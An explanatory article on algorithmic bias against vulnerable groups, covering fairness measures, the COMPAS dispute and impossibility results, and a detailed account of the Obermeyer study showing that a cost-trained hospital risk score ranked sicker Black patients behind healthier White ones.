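# Algorithmic bias against vulnerable groups in health care, search engines and public services

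## What counts as bias in an automated decision

Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency of a computer system to serve some groups worse than others, or to expose them to more harm, without good reason. Much of the research concerns automated decision systems, which make decisions about people or give officials a score or ranking on which to base decisions. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, and public agencies use them to award benefits, look for fraud and screen reports of child neglect. The stakes are highest for vulnerable groups, who are more exposed to a wrong decision or less able to contest it because of poverty, race, sex, migration, disability or age. Researchers have not agreed on a single test for bias. They use several statistical definitions, each of which captures something people reasonably mean by unfairness, but in most real populations a system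 cannot satisfy all of them.

### Three settings and their harms

A hospital network might run a programme that gives patients with complicated illnesses extra nurses, quicker appointments and someone to coordinate their doctors. Places are limited, so software gives each patient a risk score, a number used to rank people by the predicted chance or size of some future outcome, and staff offer places to those at the top. If an error ranks a patient too low, they receive only ordinary care and may never learn that they were ranked.

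Search engines also rank, but they rank pages and pictures. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that search engines are not decision systems and do not directly grant or deny anyone an opportunity. They can still do harm. Their results may answer some users' questions better than others', favour some authors and businesses over their competitors, or misrepresent a group by repeating a stereotype about it to everyone who types in a query.

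Public agencies both help people and investigate them. A score that ranks unemployed people for job support, or homeless people for housing, can fail them in the same way as the hospital's score. A score that selects benefit claims or tax returns for checking harms people when it wrongly singles them out. A claimant who did nothing wrong may have to produce years of documents, or live without payments while officials investigate.

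### From past records to a decision

Most modern risk scores come from supervised learning, in which a computer derives a formula from past cases. The textbook's chapter *Classification* sets out the steps. The developer collects records of people, such as former patients, each with a list of characteristics (age, diagnoses, earlier visits) and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. A learning algorithm then searches for the formula whose outputs come closest to the labels across the records. Least squares, for example, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The formula then computes a score for a new person from the same characteristics.

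With unlimited data, the best possible score could be read from a lookup table. For a person 176 cm tall who weighs 68 kg, the predicted risk of diabetes would be the share of people of that height and weight who have diabetes. Real data sets include too few people with any one combination, so the model has to generalise from people with similar characteristics.

A score becomes a decision only when someone chooses a threshold above which the system flags a person. If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, and the score is a true probability, flagging everyone who scores above one half minimises errors. If false alarms are more harmful, the threshold should be higher. Often capacity determines the threshold, as when an office that can make 500 visits a year takes the 500 highest scores. Either way, the threshold is a policy choice, and moving it changes who is flagged even if the model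 stays the same.

The label deserves as much attention as the formula. It is often a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as medical cost for medical need. If the proxy's errors differ between groups, the score's errors will too, which is called label bias. In fraud detection, labels may exist only for people whom officials chose to investigate, a problem called selective labels.

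Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because a model trained on many characteristics can reconstruct the missing attribute from the rest, and will do so whenever that improves its predictions. In the textbook's example, women in the United States were slightly more likely than men to visit the website Pinterest. The difference was too small for a visit to reveal anyone's sex, but a browsing history with many such differences can reveal it quite accurately.

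### Learned scores and fixed rules

Some of the automated systems that did the most damage in public services did not learn from data. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish learned models from software that applies rules officials wrote by hand, such as the conditions for a benefit. Automating a fixed rule makes decisions consistent, including the mistaken ones. Programmers may translate the policy wrongly, or fill a gap in a vague policy with a choice that no legislature approved. The software may also contain bugs. Over about twenty years, British courts relied on a flawed computer system to convict hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud. An electronic form also cannot record facts that its designers did not foresee. In one American system for allotting state-paid caregivers, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems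 because the person was an amputee.

The distinction between learned scores and fixed rules affects what an investigator should look for. A learned score is a statistical guess that will be wrong about some people, so the investigator should ask how often it is wrong and about whom. A fixed rule can be compared with the statute behind it, one case at a time. If the rule misstates the law, it may be wrong for everyone it applies to, and better training data cannot fix it. Many systems combine the two, since officials usually attach a fixed consequence to a learned score.

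### The measures, on an invented example

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) found the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent", so it helps to define the main terms using one set of numbers. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 people. A model has given everyone a high, medium or low score, and an agency flags everyone with a high score. The outcome the model predicts could be a serious illness or an incorrect benefit claim.

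| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score (flagged) | 300 people, 180 with the outcome | 100 people, 60 with the outcome |
| Medium score | 600 people, 120 with the outcome | 200 people, 40 with the outcome |
| Low score | 100 people, none with the outcome | 700 people, none with the outcome |
| Everyone | 1,000 people, 300 with the outcome | 1,000 people, 100 with the outcome |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 30% in Group A and 10% in Group B. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The invented score is calibrated because, in both groups, 60% of people with a high score have the outcome, as do 20% of those with a medium score and none of those with a low score.

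The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. It is 17% in Group A (120 of 700) and 4% in Group B (40 of 900). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. It is 40% in both groups (120 of 300 in Group A and 40 of 100 in Group B).

Whether this score is biased against Group A depends on which of these figures is used. The score is calibrated, so a high score indicates the same likelihood of the outcome in both groups. But a member of Group A without the outcome is nearly four times as likely to be flagged as a member of Group B without it. If flagging leads to a fraud investigation, this gap harms Group A because its innocent members are investigated more often. If flagging leads to extra nursing, the false negative rate matters more, because it measures the share of sick people who don't get that care.

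Calibration is also the easiest of these properties to achieve. According to *Classification*, ordinary training tends to produce it without special effort, as long as the model can infer group membership from the data. A vendor's demonstration of calibration is therefore meaningful, but it doesn't necessarily show that anyone took care over fairness.

Two further measures do not use the outcome. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out, for help or for scrutiny. Here it is 30% for Group A and 10% for Group B. The disparate impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of a reference group, so with Group A as the reference, Group B's ratio is 0.33. American discussions of discrimination law often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a standard called the four-fifths rule.

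Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a fixed cut-off of this kind is unreliable for small groups. If a system selects 30% of the reference group and six of a minority group's 20 members, the ratio of the two selection rates is 1. If it selects four of the 20 instead, the ratio is 0.67, so a difference of two people creates an apparent violation. Ferrara would replace the cut-off with a statistical test that can also give an inconclusive result when there is too little data. Equal selection rates can also mislead, because a model may favour a group on one characteristic and penalise it on another so that the effects cancel out.

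### Why the measures conflict

COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The vendor, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the score's predictions were equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants rated higher-risk did reoffend, as did 59% of the white defendants with that rating.

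Both observations can hold at once, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let p be a group's base rate, FNR its false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The people whom the system flags correctly make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom it flags by mistake. Dividing the mistaken flags by the share of the group without the outcome, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate, FPR:

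FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the invented table, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. With a base rate of 30%, the formula gives a false positive rate of 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6, or about 17%. With a base rate of 10%, it gives 0.11 × 0.67 × 0.6, or about 4%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends only on the base rate. If base rates differ and flags are equally reliable in both groups, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

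To lower Group A's false positive rate to Group B's while keeping PPV at 0.6, the system would have to miss 84% of the people in Group A who have the outcome, up from 40% now. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to let PPV differ between groups, for example by setting separate thresholds, because in the COMPAS data allowing even a small difference in PPV made a wide range of error rates possible.

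Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, with no threshold needed. They considered three conditions together. The score should be strictly calibrated within each group, so that 60% of people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome. People with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome should too.

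The proof starts with y, the average score of people with the outcome, and x, the average score of people without it. Calibration requires the scores in a group to add up to the number of its members who have the outcome. Dividing by the group's size gives (1 − p)x + py = p, where p is the base rate. This becomes x = 0.43 × (1 − y) for a base rate of 30% and x = 0.11 × (1 − y) for 10%. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means prediction is perfect. If prediction is imperfect, the two groups can have the same x and y only if their base rates are equal. In the table, where the scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, people with the outcome average 0.44 in both groups, while people without it average 0.24 in Group A and 0.06 in Group B. Even approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The same limit would apply to a panel of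 doctors or caseworkers who rated the same people.

These theorems establish that some gap must exist, but they do not determine how large it should be or who should bear it, so they do not justify every disparity. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants with no recorded reoffence probably did reoffend. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, the measured base rates and error rates may both be wrong.

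Forcing the rates to match can also do harm. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lung cancer screening, where the expected benefit of a scan outweighs its downsides above a recommended threshold of 2% risk. In data from a large American trial, 74% of Black, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants were above that threshold. Equalising the rates at 62% would raise the threshold to about 2.6% for Black patients and lower it to 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian patients. Some Black patients would then miss a scan worth having, and some Hispanic and Asian patients would have one likely to do them more harm than good. This argument is persuasive if the risk estimates are accurate for every group, but not when the score predicts a poor proxy, because the people above the threshold are then not reliably those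 who would benefit.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of bias in working systems varies considerably in what it can establish, and *Testing discrimination in practice* warns against treating a pass on any one test as proof that a system is fair. Inside audits, which test a system with access to its data, scores or code, produce the fullest numbers. Researchers with such access can match scores with later outcomes, calculate each group's error rates, and trace a gap between groups to the label or the threshold. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that access to code, documentation and training data allows far more scrutiny than queries alone.

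But an inside audit depends on accurate records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its data set had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which the charge of bias was based. Records of scores and outcomes also show little about how officials used the scores, unless they include the officials' decisions.

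Researchers who are not given inside access by a company or agency must rely on an outside audit, in which they can only feed a system inputs and record its outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes several ways to do this, including scraping (automatic copying of pages), "sock puppets" (invented user accounts) and collecting data from volunteers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that this kind of access is the necessary minimum, because the outputs come from the actual system being examined. These outputs can show that results differ between groups but seldom show why, and researchers cannot compute an error rate from them without the true outcomes.

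A controlled experiment is better at isolating a cause because the researcher changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this by sending American employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. White-sounding names brought 50% more invitations to interview than Black-sounding ones. Critics replied that a name may suggest social class as well as race. The design probably also understates discrimination, because much of it works through neighbourhoods and other circumstances that the experiment holds constant. In experiments on search users, a reaction measured in one sitting may not last.

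Interviews and long observation inside an organisation show things that statistics don't capture, such as how caseworkers treat a score they distrust, or what a wrongly stopped payment does to a household. They cannot establish how common an experience is. Public inquiries and courts can often compel officials to hand over documents and testify, and a court can rule that a system broke the law. Because they mostly take up cases in which the harm is already visible, their findings are strong evidence of how a particular system failed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many others fail in the same way.

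## A health-care risk score examined from its own records

In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, one of the most detailed inside audits of a risk score in use. They studied software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They traced the difference to the software's use of predicted costs, which hospitals treated as a measure of how much care patients needed.

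### The programme and the score

The study was set in a large academic hospital that offered extra nursing and coordination through a high-risk care management programme. Because such programmes are expensive, hospitals want to reserve places for the patients who would benefit most. But nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without the programme, so the benefit is hard to estimate. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which is open to question, and use software to predict those needs.

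The software was a commercial product typical of its class. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The paper did not name the software, but press reports, including Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019), soon identified it as Impact Pro, a product of Optum, the health services division of UnitedHealth Group.

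The software computes each patient's risk score for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, which include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score were automatically considered for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information from the patient's records to the primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

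Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial score this closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the software's objective (the quantity it was built to predict). They could also link each score to the patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. They took no payment from it and signed no confidentiality agreement restricting what they could report.

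The sample came from the hospital's primary care patients covered between 2013 and 2015 by risk-based contracts, under which an insurer passes some of the financial risk for the cost and quality of care to the hospital. It included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Many appeared in more than one year, so the data covered 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Patients reported their own race. The Black group included anyone who identified as Black, while the White group included only people who identified as White and reported no other race or ethnicity. About 71% of the sample had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The average age was 51, and 63% were women.

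### Equal scores, unequal health

The main test was whether the score was calibrated for health, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill on average. Researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had 26.3% more conditions than White patients on average (4.8 versus 3.8).

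A count of diagnoses gives little information about how severe each illness is, so the study also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients, as well as higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Extrapolating from other medical research, the study calculated that these two differences imply death rates 7.6% and 30% higher, respectively. It did not compare deaths among the hospital's own patients.

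If the programme had quickly improved the health of the people it enrolled, their later test results would have been a poor guide to how ill they were when the software scored them. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

By selection rates alone, the score appears to favour Black patients, who accounted for 11.9% of the patient-years in the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. If 3% of the sample was above the threshold, about 4.5% of Black patient-years and 2.8% of White patient-years qualified. But Black patients were also much sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. About 44% of Black patients had high blood pressure, compared with 29% of White patients, and 22% had uncomplicated diabetes, compared with 8%. A ranking that followed illness more closely would have selected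 more Black patients.

### How an accurate cost prediction misjudges need

The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A vendor who tested the score against spending would have found little sign of racial bias.

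The problem was that equally ill patients did not generate equal spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. Some of that difference reflected which conditions they had, but a gap of $1,144 remained among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

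An invented example shows how this affects a score. Ann and Beth are both 60, both insured, and both have diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease. Ann lives near the hospital and sees her specialists regularly, and her care cost $20,000 last year. Beth works irregular shifts, lives two bus rides from the clinic and misses appointments, and her care cost $10,000. Suppose that, among past patients, one year's cost was the best predictor of the next year's, and that a model trained on their records therefore predicts costs of $20,000 for Ann and $10,000 for Beth next year.

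The model predicts costs of $20,000 for Ann and $10,000 for Beth. If patients qualify automatically at $12,000, Ann qualifies and Beth does not. If nothing in their lives changes, their costs the following year are the same again. The model has then predicted both costs correctly, although the two women were equally ill and Beth was getting less care.

Beth would have to be sicker than Ann to qualify. If each condition adds $5,000 to Ann's annual spending and $2,500 to Beth's, Ann would cross the threshold with three conditions, while Beth would need five. With eight conditions, Beth would have the same $20,000 prediction as Ann with four, and both predictions would be correct. If more Black patients than White patients are in Beth's position, the Black patients at any given score will be sicker on average. The model produces this result without using race, because past spending already reflects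 the difference in access to care.

The same reasoning applies to whole groups. If spending is roughly proportional to illness, at s dollars per condition, a patient whose predicted cost is C has about C/s conditions. Two groups with the same score have the same C, so the group with the smaller s has more conditions. Dividing the hospital's average costs by its average numbers of conditions gives about $6,300 per condition for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients. If spending were strictly proportional to illness, Black patients would have 41% more conditions than White patients with the same score. The measured difference at the automatic threshold was 26.3%, so the formula is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

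In the paper's notation, R is the score, C the later cost, H the patient's health, and W and B the two groups. A score is calibrated for cost if patients with equal scores have equal average costs in both groups, or E[C | R, W] = E[C | R, B]. It is calibrated for health if E[H | R, W] = E[H | R, B]. The hospital's score came close to satisfying the first equation but not the second. Adding race to the inputs would not have fixed the calibration for health, because a model trained on cost would use race only to improve its cost predictions, and the two groups' costs already differed by only about 3% to 4% at equal scores.

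The study did not measure why spending was lower for Black patients, but it drew several possible explanations from earlier research. Poor patients may struggle to get care even when they are insured, because of transport, work or childcare. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may trust the health system less. In one experiment the study cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

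Collecting more data about each patient may not help either. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that adding a characteristic can make a score worse when the label is a poor proxy. This happens when the characteristic is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions, given the other inputs. Distance from a clinic might be an example, if people who live far away cost less but need more care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), who co-wrote the 2019 study, argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that label bias is also harder to detect than other mechanisms of algorithmic bias.

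### Why developers predicted cost

Choosing cost had some logic, because sicker people tend to cost more and one purpose of these programmes is to save money. Cost is also convenient. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer said that it summarises many health needs in one number, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies had built similar models.

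But total cost fits the programmes' purpose less well than it seems to. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing crises that send patients to hospital, and it tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. A developer interested in savings could therefore predict only avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), while one interested in illness could predict how many of a patient's chronic conditions will flare up.

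This depends partly on what the programme is for, which a hospital should settle before anyone trains a model. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, makes this the first step in measuring bias, advising organisations to work out what information an ideal algorithm would provide for the decision at hand. They can then check how far the actual label departs from it.

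### The simulated 46.5% and the retrained models

According to the paper's abstract, removing the disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" from 17.7% to 46.5%. Despite the wording, these figures are the Black share of the group above the automatic threshold, not the share of Black patients who would get help. They come from a simulation, and no hospital has achieved them with a working replacement.

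The simulation starts with the patients whom the original score placed above the 97th percentile. It replaces a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it if the Black patient has more chronic conditions, and repeats this until the White patient at the margin is no healthier than the Black patient at the margin. These replacements raise the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

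A real score could not copy this procedure, because the simulation uses patients' health as recorded during the year the score was meant to predict. The swaps also run in only one direction. A very sick White patient below the threshold never replaces a healthier patient above it, although that would happen if a hospital ranked everyone by illness. If the selected group is again 3% of the sample, the simulation selects about 12% of Black patient-years and 2% of White ones. The simulation's result is a useful measure of how many healthier White patients the original score placed ahead of sicker Black patients, but a poor forecast of what a better label would achieve.

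The researchers came closer to such a forecast by training three new models on a random two thirds of the data and testing them on the rest. The models used the same training method and excluded race, but each was trained to predict a different label. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and what share of those patients was Black.

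| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The patients selected by the health model also accounted for more of the hospital's illness and less of its spending. The total-cost and health models performed almost equally well on avoidable costs, which are closer to what the programmes can reduce. A hospital that switched to the health model would therefore have lost little of its ability to find patients with preventable emergencies.

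The 26.7% is a more realistic guide than the 46.5% to what a new label can do, because the model had to predict health from earlier data. It should be compared with the 14.1% from the study's own cost model. The commercial score's 17.7% came from a model trained on a national data set, so the difference between 17.7% and 26.7% reflects more than the change of label. The test covered only which patients would be selected. No hospital used the study's models to enroll patients, and the study did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

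### How much doctors corrected

Vendors often answer criticism of a score by saying that a professional makes the final decision. The researchers used the hospital's enrolment records to examine that defence. Programme members made up 1.3% of the patient-years in the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. The researchers then simulated other ways of filling the same number of places.

In the first simulation, the researchers kept the actual enrolment rate at each percentile of the score but chose patients at random within each percentile. The resulting group was 18.3% Black, less than one percentage point below the actual figure. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. This may overstate the correction, since the reported P value for the difference was 0.83, which is consistent with no correction.

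Better use of the available records would have made a much larger difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile produced a group that was 26.9% Black. Ignoring the original score and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health overall gave a share of 29.2%. Choosing those with the highest predicted costs gave 17.2%.

The actual members were also no sicker than a random selection would have been. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random selection and 6.4% for the selection by predicted health within each percentile. The doctors may not have judged badly, because enrolment also depended on where patients received primary care, whether they lived in a nursing home, whether their insurance had been continuous and other factors the data did not record. Whatever the reason, human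 review left the racial make-up of the programme close to what the score alone would have produced.

### The manufacturer's test and the public dispute

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

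The researchers and the company then kept the patients, inputs and training process but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This is good evidence that the label caused most of the measured bias, because little else had changed. Some improvement was to be expected, however, since the test counted chronic conditions and the new label included a measure of health.

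The company was less accommodating in public. *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, by Susan Morse of Healthcare Finance News, reports that Optum said it appreciated the researchers' work, including their confirmation that the model was "highly predictive of cost". But Optum called their conclusions, and the hospital's use of the model, "misleading". It said cost was only one of many pieces of information that hospitals should use to select patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth Group added, in a statement quoted by Government Technology, that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do". The company said that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care.

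These statements held the customer responsible for using a cost prediction for a purpose that required more information, and did not challenge the study's numbers. Whether that defence is fair depends partly on how the company described the product to hospitals. According to the paper, the score's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. In written testimony to the United States Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer proposed that developers of cost models should not be able to market them as predicting "health risks" or "health needs", and wrote that many still did so. The appeal to doctors' knowledge is weaker, because the enrolment decisions at this hospital changed the outcome so little.

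On 25 October 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments responded to the study with a letter to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. They called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not the company had intended them, according to FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The letter was the first step in an investigation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, and in it the regulators stated that New York law prohibits insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear what the investigation concluded.

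It is also unclear whether hospitals ever received a corrected product. In 2019 the researchers hoped to include their improvements in a future version. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, Obermeyer said he had worked unpaid with the company's technical teams to rebuild the algorithm, but it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version or the original (transcript published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). He added that none of the companies with similar products had publicly disavowed them.

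Obermeyer stated more firmly in his written testimony that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. When the committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, asked whether 100 million patients were still affected, Obermeyer did not confirm the number. He replied that he believed cost-predicting algorithms were still in use and had seen no evidence of their withdrawal. That is reason to doubt that the industry had fixed the problem, but it does not establish which hospitals were using which version. The large totals in this debate, such as the 150 million patients a year that Obermeyer cited at the hearing, are estimates of how many people's care involved an algorithm of this general type, not of how many people lost a place.

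### Limits of the study's design

The detailed results come from one academic hospital. The manufacturer replicated the basic pattern in national data, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to that hospital, but the replication covered only commercially insured patients. The laboratory results and the analysis of enrolment decisions were not checked nationally. Every patient in the hospital sample was also insured, so the study cannot show how the score would treat uninsured people, whose past spending may be an even worse guide to their needs.

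The 2019 study mainly compared two racial groups. Its supplement includes some data on other patients, but its classification could not be used to study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity. Obermeyer later argued that cost models would also disadvantage poor, rural and less educated patients, because these groups face similar barriers to care. The mechanism makes this plausible, but the study did not measure it. At the 2024 Senate Finance Committee hearing, Mark Sendak, a physician who helps hospitals evaluate such software, said that almost no empirical studies had examined disability bias in algorithms currently in use.

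The number of chronic conditions a patient has is an imperfect measure of need. It gives mild and life-threatening conditions the same weight and includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients had less contact with doctors, the count may have missed more of their illnesses, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The laboratory results help show severity, but they too exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

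The original records are confidential, so the study's public code comes with a synthetic data set of artificial records that imitate the real ones. Other researchers have since re-analysed the artificial records. Neither data set contains a direct measure of how much each patient would have gained from the programme. The study shows that the score ranked sicker Black patients behind healthier White ones, but not how much harm this caused, which depends on how much the extra care would have helped the Black patients.

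## Later studies that tested or disputed the health-care finding

Re-analyses of the artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues released mostly support the finding that predicting cost disadvantaged Black patients. The more serious disagreements are about whether extra care helps the sickest patients at all, whether unequal rates between groups are unfair in themselves, and whether medical formulas should use race.

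### When a model improves by ignoring data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that giving a model more inputs can worsen its predictions of the true outcome when it is trained to predict a proxy. Developers often include every characteristic they have, expecting the model to ignore the useless ones. Suppose a model uses inputs X and the developer is considering adding Z. Leaving Z out gives better predictions of the true outcome if, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving it out also helps if Z affects the predictions but is uncorrelated with the true outcome. The result holds when predictions change linearly with Z and accuracy is measured by mean squared error.

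The reason is visible in a short calculation. Let Y be the true outcome and D the amount by which adding Z changes a person's prediction. Among people with the same X, these changes average zero, because the prediction without Z is the average of the predictions with it. Adding Z therefore changes the mean squared error for the true outcome by

E[D²] − 2E[DY]

The first term is positive whenever Z changes any predictions. The second term reduces the error only if predictions tend to rise for people whose true outcome is higher. If they tend to rise for people whose true outcome is lower, E[DY] is negative and both terms add to the error. If the label were the true outcome, E[DY] would equal E[D²], so adding Z could only reduce the error.

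Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the idea with policing, where arrests are a proxy for crime. Suppose Carl and Dan each have two past arrests. Police detect half of all offences in Carl's neighbourhood and a fifth in Dan's, so Carl has committed an estimated four offences and Dan ten. If people's offending tends to move halfway towards an average of five offences, Carl will commit about 4.5 next year and Dan about 7.5. But Carl can expect 2.25 arrests and Dan 1.5. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore rank Carl as the greater risk, even though Dan is likely to commit more offences. Without neighbourhood, it will give them the same score.

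In health care, past spending plays a similar role to the neighbourhood, because it partly reflects how easily a patient gets care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on the artificial records to predict the following year's cost. One used 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then simulated enrolling the patients with the highest scores and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases a year later. At every programme size they tried, using the smaller model led to the enrolment of more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

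This gives a hospital with only cost labels a way to reduce the problem, although a better label would address it more directly. But the condition depends on the true outcome, which developers usually cannot observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring that outcome for a small sample, or simulating it under a range of assumptions. They tried simulation on 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. Including the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime under some assumptions about crime in heavily policed areas, but not under others.

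Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) show in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* that following the common advice to fit a separate model for each racial group can introduce unfairness when the label is a biased proxy for need. Separate models predict the proxy more accurately for each group, so they also more accurately reproduce the difference between the groups in how the proxy relates to need.

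### The cost label in other analyses

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) also identified cost as the problem, using a different method. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, they estimated how many records a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's data. If the estimates differ greatly for patients with the same label, the label probably picks out different kinds of patients in each group. The researchers used 1,024 of the artificial records, balanced by race. Among patients rated high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group would need about 39% more records than the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The test needed only 3% of the data, so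 it could be a practical early check on a proposed label. However, the result does not replicate the original finding because it came from the same artificial records.

*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) provides more independent evidence from a nationally representative American survey that follows people for two years. Among people surveyed in 2015 and 2016, 10.7% of White people and 7.1% of Black people were in the top tenth for second-year spending. Within that top tenth, Black people averaged 3.8 major conditions, compared with 3.5 for White people, and 4.9 nights in hospital, compared with 2.6.

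The pattern is the same as in the hospital study, but the difference in illness is much smaller. In the 2014–2015 group it was almost zero, at 3.74 conditions compared with 3.69. Across the whole survey population, Black people reported slightly fewer major conditions than White people, though they rated their own health slightly worse. The survey therefore supports the claim that Black patients are less often selected because of high spending, but it is weaker evidence of a large gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same spending.

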